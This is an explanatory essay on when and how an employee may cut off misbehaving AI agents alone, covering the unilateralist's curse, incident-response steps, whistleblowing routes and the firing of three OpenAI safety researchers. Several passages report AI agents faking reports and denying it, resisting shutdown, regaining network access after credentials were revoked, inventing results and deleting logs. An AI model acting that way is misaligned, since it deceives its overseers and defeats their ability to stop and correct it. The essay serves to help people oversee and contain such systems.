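Employees in the same company look at the same dashboards and have similar training, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make the curse less severe, but they also make a second opinion less valuable. Suppose half of each person's 2% chance of error comes from a misleading alert that fools everybody. The chance of at least one needless stop among 50 people falls from 64% to about 40%, because their mistakes now tend to happen together. But a colleague asked for a second opinion would confirm an engineer's mistaken judgment about half the time, instead of one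 time in 50.

Hospitals have tried this remedy on a large scale by requiring two nurses to check some medicines. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites research by Westbrook and colleagues, who found that nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks but that only about 1% were fully independent. In most cases, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second. The checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, calls the second check "performative at best". The nurses lacked the time and staff to do it properly, and some thought it pointless for medicines they gave every day.

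A frightened engineer who phones a colleague and says "the agents are breaking into someone's server, can I cut them off?" will probably get the same kind of check. The review recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine with the original order before seeing the first nurse's result. The engineer could send her colleague the raw logs and ask what they show before giving her own view. This might delay the disconnection by a minute or two. Disconnections are rarer than doses of medicine, so boredom is less likely to weaken the second check, but time pressure easily could.

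A company might instead use an AI model as the second reader, since it is available at 02:10. Using several models helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and calculated that the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Asking the same model again added almost nothing. Open-weight models from different families still had correlations of around 0.6, though this is on a different scale from Hossain and colleagues' figure.

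The two main studies of model families disagree somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on whether models approved the same bad items. Choosing a reader from another developer may still be sensible, but it does not guarantee that its errors will be independent.

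Li and Hai also tested how many votes a committee should require. With simple majority voting, the average loss was 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number based on how much worse one mistake was than the other reduced the loss to 52.50, and also allowing for shared errors reduced it only a little further, to 50.77. The tests used benchmark questions with known answers, not live incidents, but the results suggest that a company should first decide which mistake is worse.

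### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for people who could each take or block an action alone. Each should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They might share their evidence and reasoning, or demand stronger evidence as the group grows, since whoever acts alone probably has the most extreme estimate. They might also follow a rule about who decides, even when they disagree with the decision. Letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, but Bostrom and colleagues prefer existing institutions or a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each person should predict how it would go.

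The principle is meant to correct for too few actions as well as too many, so it supports obeying company policy and waiting less than it first appears to. A policy that depends on someone who doesn't answer at night will produce too few stops. Imagining a vote among the colleagues who can change the network would help the engineer more. If they saw these logs, most of them would probably block the route, but it's less clear that most would revoke everything. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the action affects, including, in this case, the other company, which would presumably want the logins to end.

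*rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse affects only people who ignore what others' inaction implies. Suppose three engineers separately judge whether a danger is real, and each is right 75% of the time. One thinks it is real, then learns that the other two disagree. If the danger was 50% likely before they examined it, she should now put it at 25%. The same reasoning would be a mistake at 02:10, because her colleagues haven't seen the logs and she can't infer anything from their inaction. It can also mislead a group. Each rider at Davis station, for example, might have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

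The essay concedes that careful reasoners still make mistakes in both directions. In its model, 15 people are each right 75% of the time, and a person who thinks acting would be good does so only about 15% of the time. At least one person would still act about 43% of the time when action was harmful, and nobody would act about 18% of the time when it was needed. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time if their errors were independent.

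Other critics think the principle would discourage people who are already too timid. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists pressures that hold people back, including loyalty, punishment and conformity, and names Petrov among those who did good by acting alone. Petrov is a weak example because he phoned his superiors. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a better one, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They accept that the principle might have done harm in the past, but suggest that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures.

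Armstrong accepts the theory but questions how often it matters, because institutions such as drug trials already catch many individual mistakes. He expects the curse to be most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and in 2016 he put future AI in all three groups. That doesn't settle what an employee should do, because either leaving a dangerous agent connected or wrongly disconnecting one could be the rare disaster.

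Experiments give the critics partial support. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight studies with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. People who could impose an outcome on everyone usually did so too often, because they acted when it looked only slightly better than the alternative and forgot that others might know more. But they also feared sole responsibility for a bad result, which made them more cautious when they knew the stakes were high and only a few people could act.

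The engineer at 02:10 is in that second situation. Some pilots continue unstable landings, which suggests that people at work may hold back from stopping something even when they have full authority to do so. A general instruction to be less willing to act alone would therefore help most during office hours, when dozens of people could each revoke every credential. At night it might discourage the only person on duty from making a $20,000 cutoff.

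## Escalating, disconnecting and handing the decision back

An employee who disconnects an AI system without permission should do so in a way that lets other people correct her. Ordinary cybersecurity practice already includes much of the procedure. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, covers cyberattacks in general. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate, is joint guidance on AI agents from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries.

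Both documents mainly address organisations, which can prepare in advance. NIST expects a company's policy to state which roles may "confiscate, disconnect, or shut down technology assets". The employer in the invented case has done this, but the only person it named isn't answering the phone. The procedure below adapts the official guidance to that situation. It is a proposal, not a published standard.

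### A minute-by-minute log

The table continues the invented case, and everything in it after 02:10 is one invented way the night might go.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The engineer sees the logins. She writes down the time, the agents involved and the server's address, and copies the log lines to a folder the agents can't reach. |
| 02:11 | She sends the raw log lines to a colleague and asks what they show. |
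| 02:12 | She phones the infrastructure lead, then the lead's manager and the security team's night number. Nobody answers, and she leaves messages. |
| 02:15 | She posts a written warning that she will block the outbound route at 02:20. |
| 02:18 | The colleague replies that agents seem to be logging in to an outside company's server. Neither of them can find an agreement that allows it. |
| 02:20 | She blocks the route and announces it in the same minute. |
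| 02:22 | She checks whether the logins have stopped and whether anything else has broken. |
| 02:30 | She sends a first report. |
| 02:41 | The lead's manager calls back, and she hands over the decision. |
| 02:50 | The manager orders the route reopened. She records that she disagrees. |

### Before the cut

The engineer should write things down as they happen, because she will later have to explain what she knew at each moment. NIST accepts any reliable method, including a paper logbook. She should keep what she saw separate from what she concluded. For example, "Agent 14 logged in to this address at 02:10" is an observation, and "the agents are attacking someone" is a conclusion that may turn out to be wrong.

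NIST advises responders to confirm that an incident has occurred before they estimate how serious and urgent it is. The second reader helps confirm this, provided he sees the raw logs before he hears her opinion. If he finds signs of an agreed test, she should wait and investigate. If he doesn't reply, she can go ahead without him at the deadline.

The agents are a poor source of second opinions. In an experiment Perez describes, AI agents doing financial work under threat of dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when researchers confronted them. The engineer's agents may not behave like this, but she has no quick way to tell.

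The security team's inbox might be a better source. NIST advises companies to prepare for reports from outsiders who believe a company system is attacking theirs. A complaint from the other company at 02:05 would be strong evidence that it never agreed to a test.

When the engineer phones people, she should ask them for a decision. The word "escalate" can cause confusion, because NIST uses "escalation" for adding people or time to a response and "elevation" for involving more senior managers. Someone who hears that she wants to escalate might offer extra help when she needs a yes or no.

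The deadline gives anyone with authority a last chance to object, and it later shows how long she waited. If nobody answers, she still doesn't have permission. Waiting isn't the cheapest choice either. At the $1 million an hour assumed earlier, ten minutes of a real break-in does about $167,000 of harm, roughly eight times the cost of the block. She waits because the decision may belong to somebody else. If she were sure that her mandate covered the outbound route, the right choice would be to block it first and phone afterwards. If the agents were deleting data, even a five-minute deadline would be too long.

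Her written warning at 02:15 might look like this:

> Since at least 02:10, our test agents have been logging in to another company's server with what looks like a leaked password. I saved the logs in the incident folder. I haven't found an agreement that allows this, but I'm still looking. I need a decision from someone with authority over these agents. If I hear nothing by 02:20, I will block their outbound route. This will cost about $20,000, and we can undo it. I don't plan to revoke their credentials, which would cost about $400,000. You can reach me on the on-call number to stop me or take over.

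The message describes what will happen, and what will be lost, if the reader does nothing. It leaves out the leaked password, which everyone who can read the channel would otherwise see.

### Choosing the cut

Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or take away its tools. An employee is likely to have some of the options in the following table. The descriptions are rough, and how quickly each option works varies a lot between systems.

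| Cut | Reach | Speed | Side effects | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credential | Everything that uses the credential, wherever it runs | Usually works at the next check, but open sessions may last until they expire | Other agents and services that share the credential fail too | Staff can issue a new credential but must update everything that used the old one |
| One tool | One kind of action, such as sending email | Works when the agent next tries to use the tool | Tasks that need the tool stall, and the agent may try another one | Staff can usually switch the tool back on |
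| Outbound network access | Direct traffic from the agents to the outside world | Stops new connections within seconds or minutes, but staff may have to close existing ones separately | Downloads and outside services fail, while work inside the company can continue | Staff remove the block and restart any stalled tasks |
| The whole run | Every process that staff know about and end | Takes seconds to minutes | Unsaved work disappears, and some tasks stay half done | Staff can restart from the last saved point, but anything after it is gone |

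The engineer is looking for the narrowest cut that will work. Switching off a tool is often the mildest choice, but it helps little if the agents can write and run their own programs, since they can probably build a substitute. Revoking a credential is more reliable, but under the policy only the lead may do that.

She could also block only the address of the other company's server, which would cost almost nothing. But agents that found one leaked password may have found others, so she would have to watch for the next address and block that too. If cutting the whole outbound route would interrupt something important, blocking the single address is a reasonable first step. Otherwise, blocking the whole route is worth the $20,000 because it also covers servers she doesn't know about.

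Typing an instruction to stop doesn't replace any of these cuts. In the shutdown experiments that Perez reviews, Schlatter and colleagues moved the command to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages, and most models became more likely to resist. A firmer instruction may therefore achieve less than a network rule that the agents can't change.

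One engineer working alone at night shouldn't leave the agents connected to see what they do next when somebody else's server is at stake. Security teams sometimes delay cutting off human intruders and divert them into an isolated environment where staff can watch them. NIST warns that the delay is dangerous because the intruder may gain more access or reach other systems, and it advises responders to talk to the legal department first.

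She should also say how long she means the cut to last. NIST distinguishes emergency workarounds that staff must remove within hours, temporary ones that last up to two weeks, and permanent solutions. Hers is an emergency workaround, so she might set a review for 08:00. A review is safer than a block that expires automatically, which would reconnect the agents even if nobody had looked at the problem.

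She announces the block as soon as she makes it. The announcement needs to include her name, the time, what she blocked, why, and how to undo it. If she leaves out how to undo it, the company can't reverse her decision without first finding her, which removes much of the reason for choosing a reversible step.

### When the cut goes wrong

At 02:22 the engineer's screen shows that the logins have stopped, but they may be continuing where it doesn't show them. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials in July, but they got back onto the internet by making an internal package service send requests on their behalf. A block on the agents' own traffic would miss a route like that. The engineer should check the traffic of the services the agents can use, and any other credentials they hold.

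Some agents may also be missing from her list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can start other agents that operators don't always see. They also warn about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up. An agent on such a system might keep working after someone has revoked its permission. The agencies recommend a register of authorised agents that staff regularly compare with the agents actually running. If her company has a register, that comparison is probably the quickest way to find any she missed. NIST adds that after a superficial search, an incident can continue indefinitely on targets nobody has checked.

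The cut could also break something useful. She may see alerts from an unrelated system within minutes, or customers may report errors. If the broken service matters more than the break-in, for example because someone's safety depends on it, she should undo the block at once and try a narrower one. Some of the damage may be harder to notice. In a scenario the agencies describe, some agents in a group fail, others respond by inventing results, and the rest accept those results as true. The engineer's agents will still be running inside the company after the block, so somebody should check what they produce after 02:20 before using it.

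Software can also undo the cut. Many companies use programs that restart failed jobs or reset a network's settings to an approved version. The usual signs are a block that disappears without anyone's name on the change, or logins that resume a fixed time after each attempt to stop them. She needs to find the program's owner, or pause the program herself if she has the authority, before she puts the block back.

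But before restoring a block, she has to know who or what removed it. If a program removed it, no person has considered the question, and she can restore the block for the reasons she had at 02:20. If it was a colleague with no more authority than she has, she should phone him, because otherwise they may keep undoing each other's work. If it was someone with authority over the agents, that person has made the decision and she should leave the route open.

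Finally, colleagues may mistake the block for an attack. A sudden network change early on a Saturday looks suspicious, and NIST advises companies to monitor their own staff for unusual activity. The security team might lock the engineer's account, reverse the block or start investigating a second incident. If her account stops working shortly after the cut, this is probably why. She can reduce the risk by using her own account, putting her name on the change and announcing it where the security team will see it. If someone makes the cut secretly, even with good intentions, colleagues have little reason to assume it wasn't sabotage.

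### Preserving the evidence

Perez surveyed forty legal and policy documents on AI governance and found that none fully explains what people must preserve after a stop. The general principle is to save first whatever will disappear soonest. On a running system, that means the contents of the computer's memory and its open connections, followed by the agents' messages and written reasoning, and then the ordinary logs. The engineer should also save the network settings as they were before she changed them.

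The kind of cut affects how much of this survives. Ending the whole run clears the memory. Blocking the outbound route leaves the processes available to examine, but agents that are still running may be able to change the records. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates. When someone asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. They recommend keeping agents where they can't write to logs. If the employer hasn't done this, the engineer should first copy the logs to a place the agents can't reach, provided this takes only a minute or so.

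Even the monitoring tools may be exposed. Axios reports that the secrets OpenAI's agents read included credentials for sensors in the company's own security monitoring tool. An accurate log can also mislead. If an intruder takes control of a trusted agent, for instance, the log will show that agent's name beside everything the intruder does.

Responders often discover only later that evidence has been lost, when they find a gap in the log or learn that a temporary machine no longer exists. As a precaution, they can compute a hash of each saved file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. NIST treats the data that responders collect as evidence even when prosecution is unlikely, and advises companies to limit who can see it because it may contain details of security flaws or of people who have done something wrong.

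She shouldn't use the leaked password herself to see what the agents did on the other company's server, because that would be another unauthorised login. The other company can examine its own logs.

### The first report

By 02:30 the immediate work is done and the engineer knows enough to write a proper report. NIST suggests recording a summary of each incident, the signs of compromise, the progress and expected timing of each action, and the next steps. She should also state what she was and wasn't authorised to do.

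> First report, Saturday 02:30\
> Summary: Our test agents logged in to another company's server with what looks like a leaked password. I blocked their outbound route at 02:20. I have seen no logins since, but I haven't checked every route.\
> Evidence: Log copies are in the incident folder. A colleague read the raw logs and also thinks these are logins to an outside company.\
> Contacts: I started trying to reach the infrastructure lead, the lead's manager and the security team at 02:12. Nobody answered.\
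> Authority: Our policy lets only the lead change the agents' credentials, and I haven't touched them. I'm not sure whether the policy also covers the route.\
> What I don't know: whether the other company agreed to a test, what the agents did on its server, and whether they have other passwords.\
> Decisions needed: whether to keep the block, whether to revoke the credentials, and who will tell the other company.\
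> To undo the block: Remove the network rule I added at 02:20. It has my name on it.\
> Next: I'm checking the other routes and will finish by 02:45. I will phone the lead and the manager again every 15 minutes. If the block is still in place at 08:00, someone needs to review it.

The report should be easy for a tired person to read on a phone, and it should admit mistakes. If she had blocked the wrong route first, for example, the summary should say so. An investigator who later learns from the logs that the report left something out will be less inclined to believe the rest.

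### Handing over the decision

When the manager calls at 02:41, the engineer should first make sure that the manager is authorized to decide in the lead's absence, because being senior isn't enough. She should then explain the evidence, what she did, how to undo it and what she still doesn't know.

The handover should be explicit. A manager who has just woken up may say "Thanks, I'll look at it in the morning", which could mean that the block should stay or that the manager hasn't understood the problem. The engineer can ask, "Are you taking over the decision, and do you want the block to stay until then?" and write down the answer and the time. If the call drops before the manager answers, the engineer still has no decision, and the block stays while she calls back.

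The manager's most urgent task may be to warn the other company, which can't change the leaked password until it knows about the leak. NIST advises companies to notify affected outsiders as the law and their contracts require, and to leave contact with police and regulators to designated people. Now that someone with authority is on the phone, the engineer should leave the notice to the manager, but she should make sure the manager decides who will send it and when. If her company refuses to tell anyone, she may need to use the formal channels for reporting a concern.

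In the invented log, the manager believes that the other company agreed to a test and orders the route reopened at 02:50. The engineer can ask to see the agreement. If the manager can't find it before Monday, the engineer can recommend keeping the block until then, because the block would do little harm compared with a real break-in. The manager may still say no. The engineer's note might read: "02:50. The manager ordered the route reopened, believing that the other company agreed to a test. I haven't seen an agreement and recommended keeping the block until we find it."

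A note like this is more useful than a general complaint because it shows what the decision depended on. If the agreement turns up, everyone can see that the manager was right, and if it doesn't, the company knows which belief to examine.

Accepting the reversal means the engineer doesn't obstruct it, but she doesn't necessarily have to reopen the route herself. If she believes reopening it would help a break-in, she can refuse and tell the manager how to remove the block or who else can do it. Her employer may still discipline her for refusing, but she has left the decision with the person entitled to make it.

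### When the emergency ends

The engineer had a reason to act alone because serious harm was under way and nobody with authority could respond in time. That justification ends as soon as either condition no longer holds. In the log, it ends at 02:41, when the manager takes over, even though the danger to the other company may continue. It could have ended earlier if the other company had changed the password and the agents had no other way of doing harm.

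NIST says that recovering from a cyberattack often takes weeks or months, and it advises companies to declare recovery over according to criteria they have set. During that time, people may argue at length about whether the agents are safe to reconnect. The engineer can take part, but having disconnected them at 02:20 gives her no special right to decide.

If nobody answers all night, the emergency lasts as long as the danger does. When her shift ends, she should brief the next on-call engineer as she would have briefed the lead. If that colleague has no more authority than she does, he must keep trying to reach someone who can decide.

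Once the manager has decided, putting the block back would override that decision, as would hiding the instructions for removing it or refusing to hand over a password the manager needs. The command to restore the block is the same one she used at 02:20, but she acted then because no decision was available. Overriding the manager now would have to meet the stricter standard for acting against an explicit refusal, and this break-in doesn't meet it.

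New evidence can change this. Suppose that at 03:10, after the route reopens, the engineer sees the agents enter a hospital's server and start changing patients' records. The manager's decision covered only a test that one company had supposedly agreed to, so she should call the manager again at once. If neither the manager nor anyone else with authority answers, she is in a new emergency and may block the route again, but she has to announce and record the block and hand the decision over, just as she did the first time.

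## Reporting a concern inside and outside the company

Suppose, in the invented case, that by Monday nobody has found the agreement the manager relied on, and the engineer's company won't tell the other company that its password has leaked. The manager's decision to reopen the route stands, but the engineer can still report what she knows to more senior people or to people outside the company.

The table compares the main routes. The speeds are rough estimates.

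| Route | What it can achieve | Likely speed | Main risk to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior management | A stop, a warning to outsiders or a reversed decision | Minutes to days | The people she criticises control her career |
| Safety committee | A closer review, and sometimes an order | Days to weeks | Colleagues can often guess who complained |
| Anonymous channel | An investigation that doesn't start with her name | Weeks to months | The details of the report may identify her |
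| Board of directors | An order to executives, or their removal | Days to months | She has gone over the executives' heads |
| Regulator | Demands for documents, fines or a lawsuit | Months to years | The law may not cover her kind of concern |
| Outside evaluator | An independent examination and a public report | Weeks to months | The company may treat the conversation as a leak |
| Press | Public and political pressure | Days to months | She has little legal protection if someone identifies her |

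### Routes inside the company

Going to a more senior manager helps most when that person hasn't heard about the problem. It would probably have done little for the two OpenAI employees whose warning had already reached top executives.

Safety committees can examine a concern more thoroughly than a busy executive can, but their powers vary. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay the release of a model. The company's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to executives. An employee who is worried about agents already running inside the company should ask for a specific action, such as pausing a test, and find out whether the committee can order it.

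California law requires the largest AI developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Monthly updates may be fast enough for a concern about how the company trains its next model, but they are far too slow for a break-in. Anonymity would also give the engineer little protection, because only a few people saw the logs that night and her name is on the network rule.

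Directors can overrule executives but usually depend on them for information. In early 2024, OpenAI's board was considering the results of an investigation into its chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information confidentially with the investigators.

Taking a concern to the board can also be risky. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The blogger thezvi writes that Aschenbrenner believes he was really fired for raising security concerns with the board.

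### Regulators, evaluators and journalists

A regulator can demand documents that an employee has no right to take. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Employees are well placed to give evidence about a company's culture. But the suit came four months after the attack, so a report to a regulator is more likely to change a company's later conduct than to affect what its agents are doing when the report is made.

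Outside evaluators tend to work faster. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it ended. But evaluators can't order a company to stop anything, and they usually need its permission to see the evidence.

The press can publish employees' concerns without the company's permission. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some people wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

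OpenAI replied it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to delays in training a recent model. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

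These sources were worried about their companies' overall direction. Executives already knew about the disagreement, and public pressure might change their minds. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how many still work at the companies or how many hold each view.

The press would be much less useful to the engineer. A journalist needs time to check the story, and publishing it before the other company has changed its password could help other intruders.

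### The Right to Warn letter and the companies' policies

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

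That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements that kept staff from speaking openly about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements against criticism about risk, and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed.

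OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI, out of seven developers, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Other developers may have published more of theirs since then, and companies revise these documents often, so an employee should check the current version before relying on it.

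| Company | Published rules | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its 2024 policy offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation for reports made in good faith | Which conversations with outside researchers need permission |
| Anthropic | The 2024 version of its safety policy promised anonymous reporting, a route to the board and no contractual ban on raising safety concerns | How many reports staff have made, and with what results |
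| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation and explains how to report misconduct | Whether concerns about AI models go through a separate process |
| Meta | Its general code of conduct has similar provisions | Whether concerns about AI models go through a separate process |

A ban on retaliation is hard to rely on when the employee and the company disagree about why she lost her job. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

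### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper about the written reasoning that many AI models produce before they answer. They argued that companies should preserve this reasoning because it lets people monitor what a model is doing. By the summer of 2026 they were worried about new designs that would do more of their thinking without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging AI companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist,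 Jakub Pachocki. In August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation, and Korbak says the two communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the messaging app Signal. METR's access had already caused some friction. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he warned that METR wouldn't see enough. In July, Wang and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development.

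On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the article "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

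On October 8, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, and the company answered publicly the next day. Neither side seems to dispute the sequence of events above, but they disagree about what it means.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | They prioritised safety, and the stated reasons were a pretext |
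| Contact with outsiders | The misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| Signal | The company hadn't approved it, but it wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| An executive's email | The company had no problem with the access itself | OpenAI told Wang that she was losing her job for repeatedly accessing it |
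| Explanation given | It generally keeps individual employment matters private | They received nothing in writing |

Each researcher reports a different explanation from the company. Korbak says it objected to how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that "talking to METR" was his job (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). He also says nobody told him what he had said wrong or when he had said it (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

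Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Wang once needed access to the executive's inbox for her work. She says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive email by mistake in September and reported it immediately.

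OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns, in a statement published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These descriptions are consistent with one another, but none identifies a document, message or recipient. An employer may have good reasons to keep such details private, including fairness to the people it fired, but without those details nobody outside the company can check the accusation.

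Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The company fired three of its most outspoken safety researchers on the same day, but this doesn't by itself show whether the leak was the real reason or an excuse. The leak concerned a design that worried safety researchers in particular, and they were the people most likely to discuss it with outsiders, so investigators would have looked at them first either way. Both sides could also be partly right, since an employee may break a real rule and still receive a harsher punishment because she has annoyed her managers.

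OpenAI's account would be much stronger if the company showed an independent reviewer a message containing confidential information, as would the researchers' account if it turned out that many other employees had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs. Balesni has expressed some doubt about the motive, saying publicly that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation", carried out by tired and paranoid people after a difficult summer.

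In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as a warning about self-regulation. OpenAI made the accusation, investigated it and decided the punishment, and no independent body could give the public a second opinion. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral, but this argument doesn't depend on whether the researchers leaked anything.

### An unclear mandate to speak to outsiders

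Korbak's job included talking to METR, but not necessarily about every subject. The published accounts don't show what he and Greenblatt discussed. In a hypothetical case, they could have discussed the Hugging Face logs as part of the investigation, which was clearly within Korbak's mandate, then moved on in the same chat to future model designs, which may not have been. Greenblatt's own position made the two subjects harder to separate, because he was working for METR on the investigation while campaigning on the design of future models.

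The choice of app caused a separate problem. Disappearing messages protect a conversation if somebody steals a phone, but they also delete the evidence of what people said. If the researchers' chats were innocent, the missing messages might have shown it. An employee who talks to an outside evaluator about a sensitive matter is safer using an employer-approved channel that keeps a record. If she needs to discuss the employer's own misconduct, she should speak to a lawyer first and not assume that her personal phone will stay private.

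The company could prevent much of this confusion with a short written permission that lists which outsiders employees may speak to, what they may discuss, which channels they may use and whom to ask when in doubt. In their letter, the three researchers similarly urged OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as thezvi quotes it.

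Unclear rules may also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is an interested party reporting what others said, so his account can't show how common this fear is. The fear is plausible, though, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of not doing the same.

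The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut off METR. That hasn't happened. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let them examine its safety work from inside the company. OpenAI gives them access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems.

Their access to employees is more limited. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts them but isn't on a pre-approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to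 speak to other employees and it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) reports these terms and argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

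The terms are at least clearer than whatever applied to Korbak. Employees on the list know that they may speak, and those who aren't on it know that the assessors will have to tell the company. But an unlisted employee may be the one with something to report about her managers, and the terms give her a strong reason not to contact the assessors.

Anthropic announced a different arrangement in the autumn. It gave METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. This probably makes it easier to mention an unexpected problem than at OpenAI, where employees first need to know whether they may talk at all. It still wouldn't have settled everything for the OpenAI researchers, since their main worry was about model architectures.

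### Which reports the law protects

Whether an employee has legal protection depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells. The table simplifies the main laws.

| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff who handle the most serious safety risks at frontier AI developers | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem |
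| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | A suspected breach of law | A government agency, or a person inside the company with authority over them or the problem |
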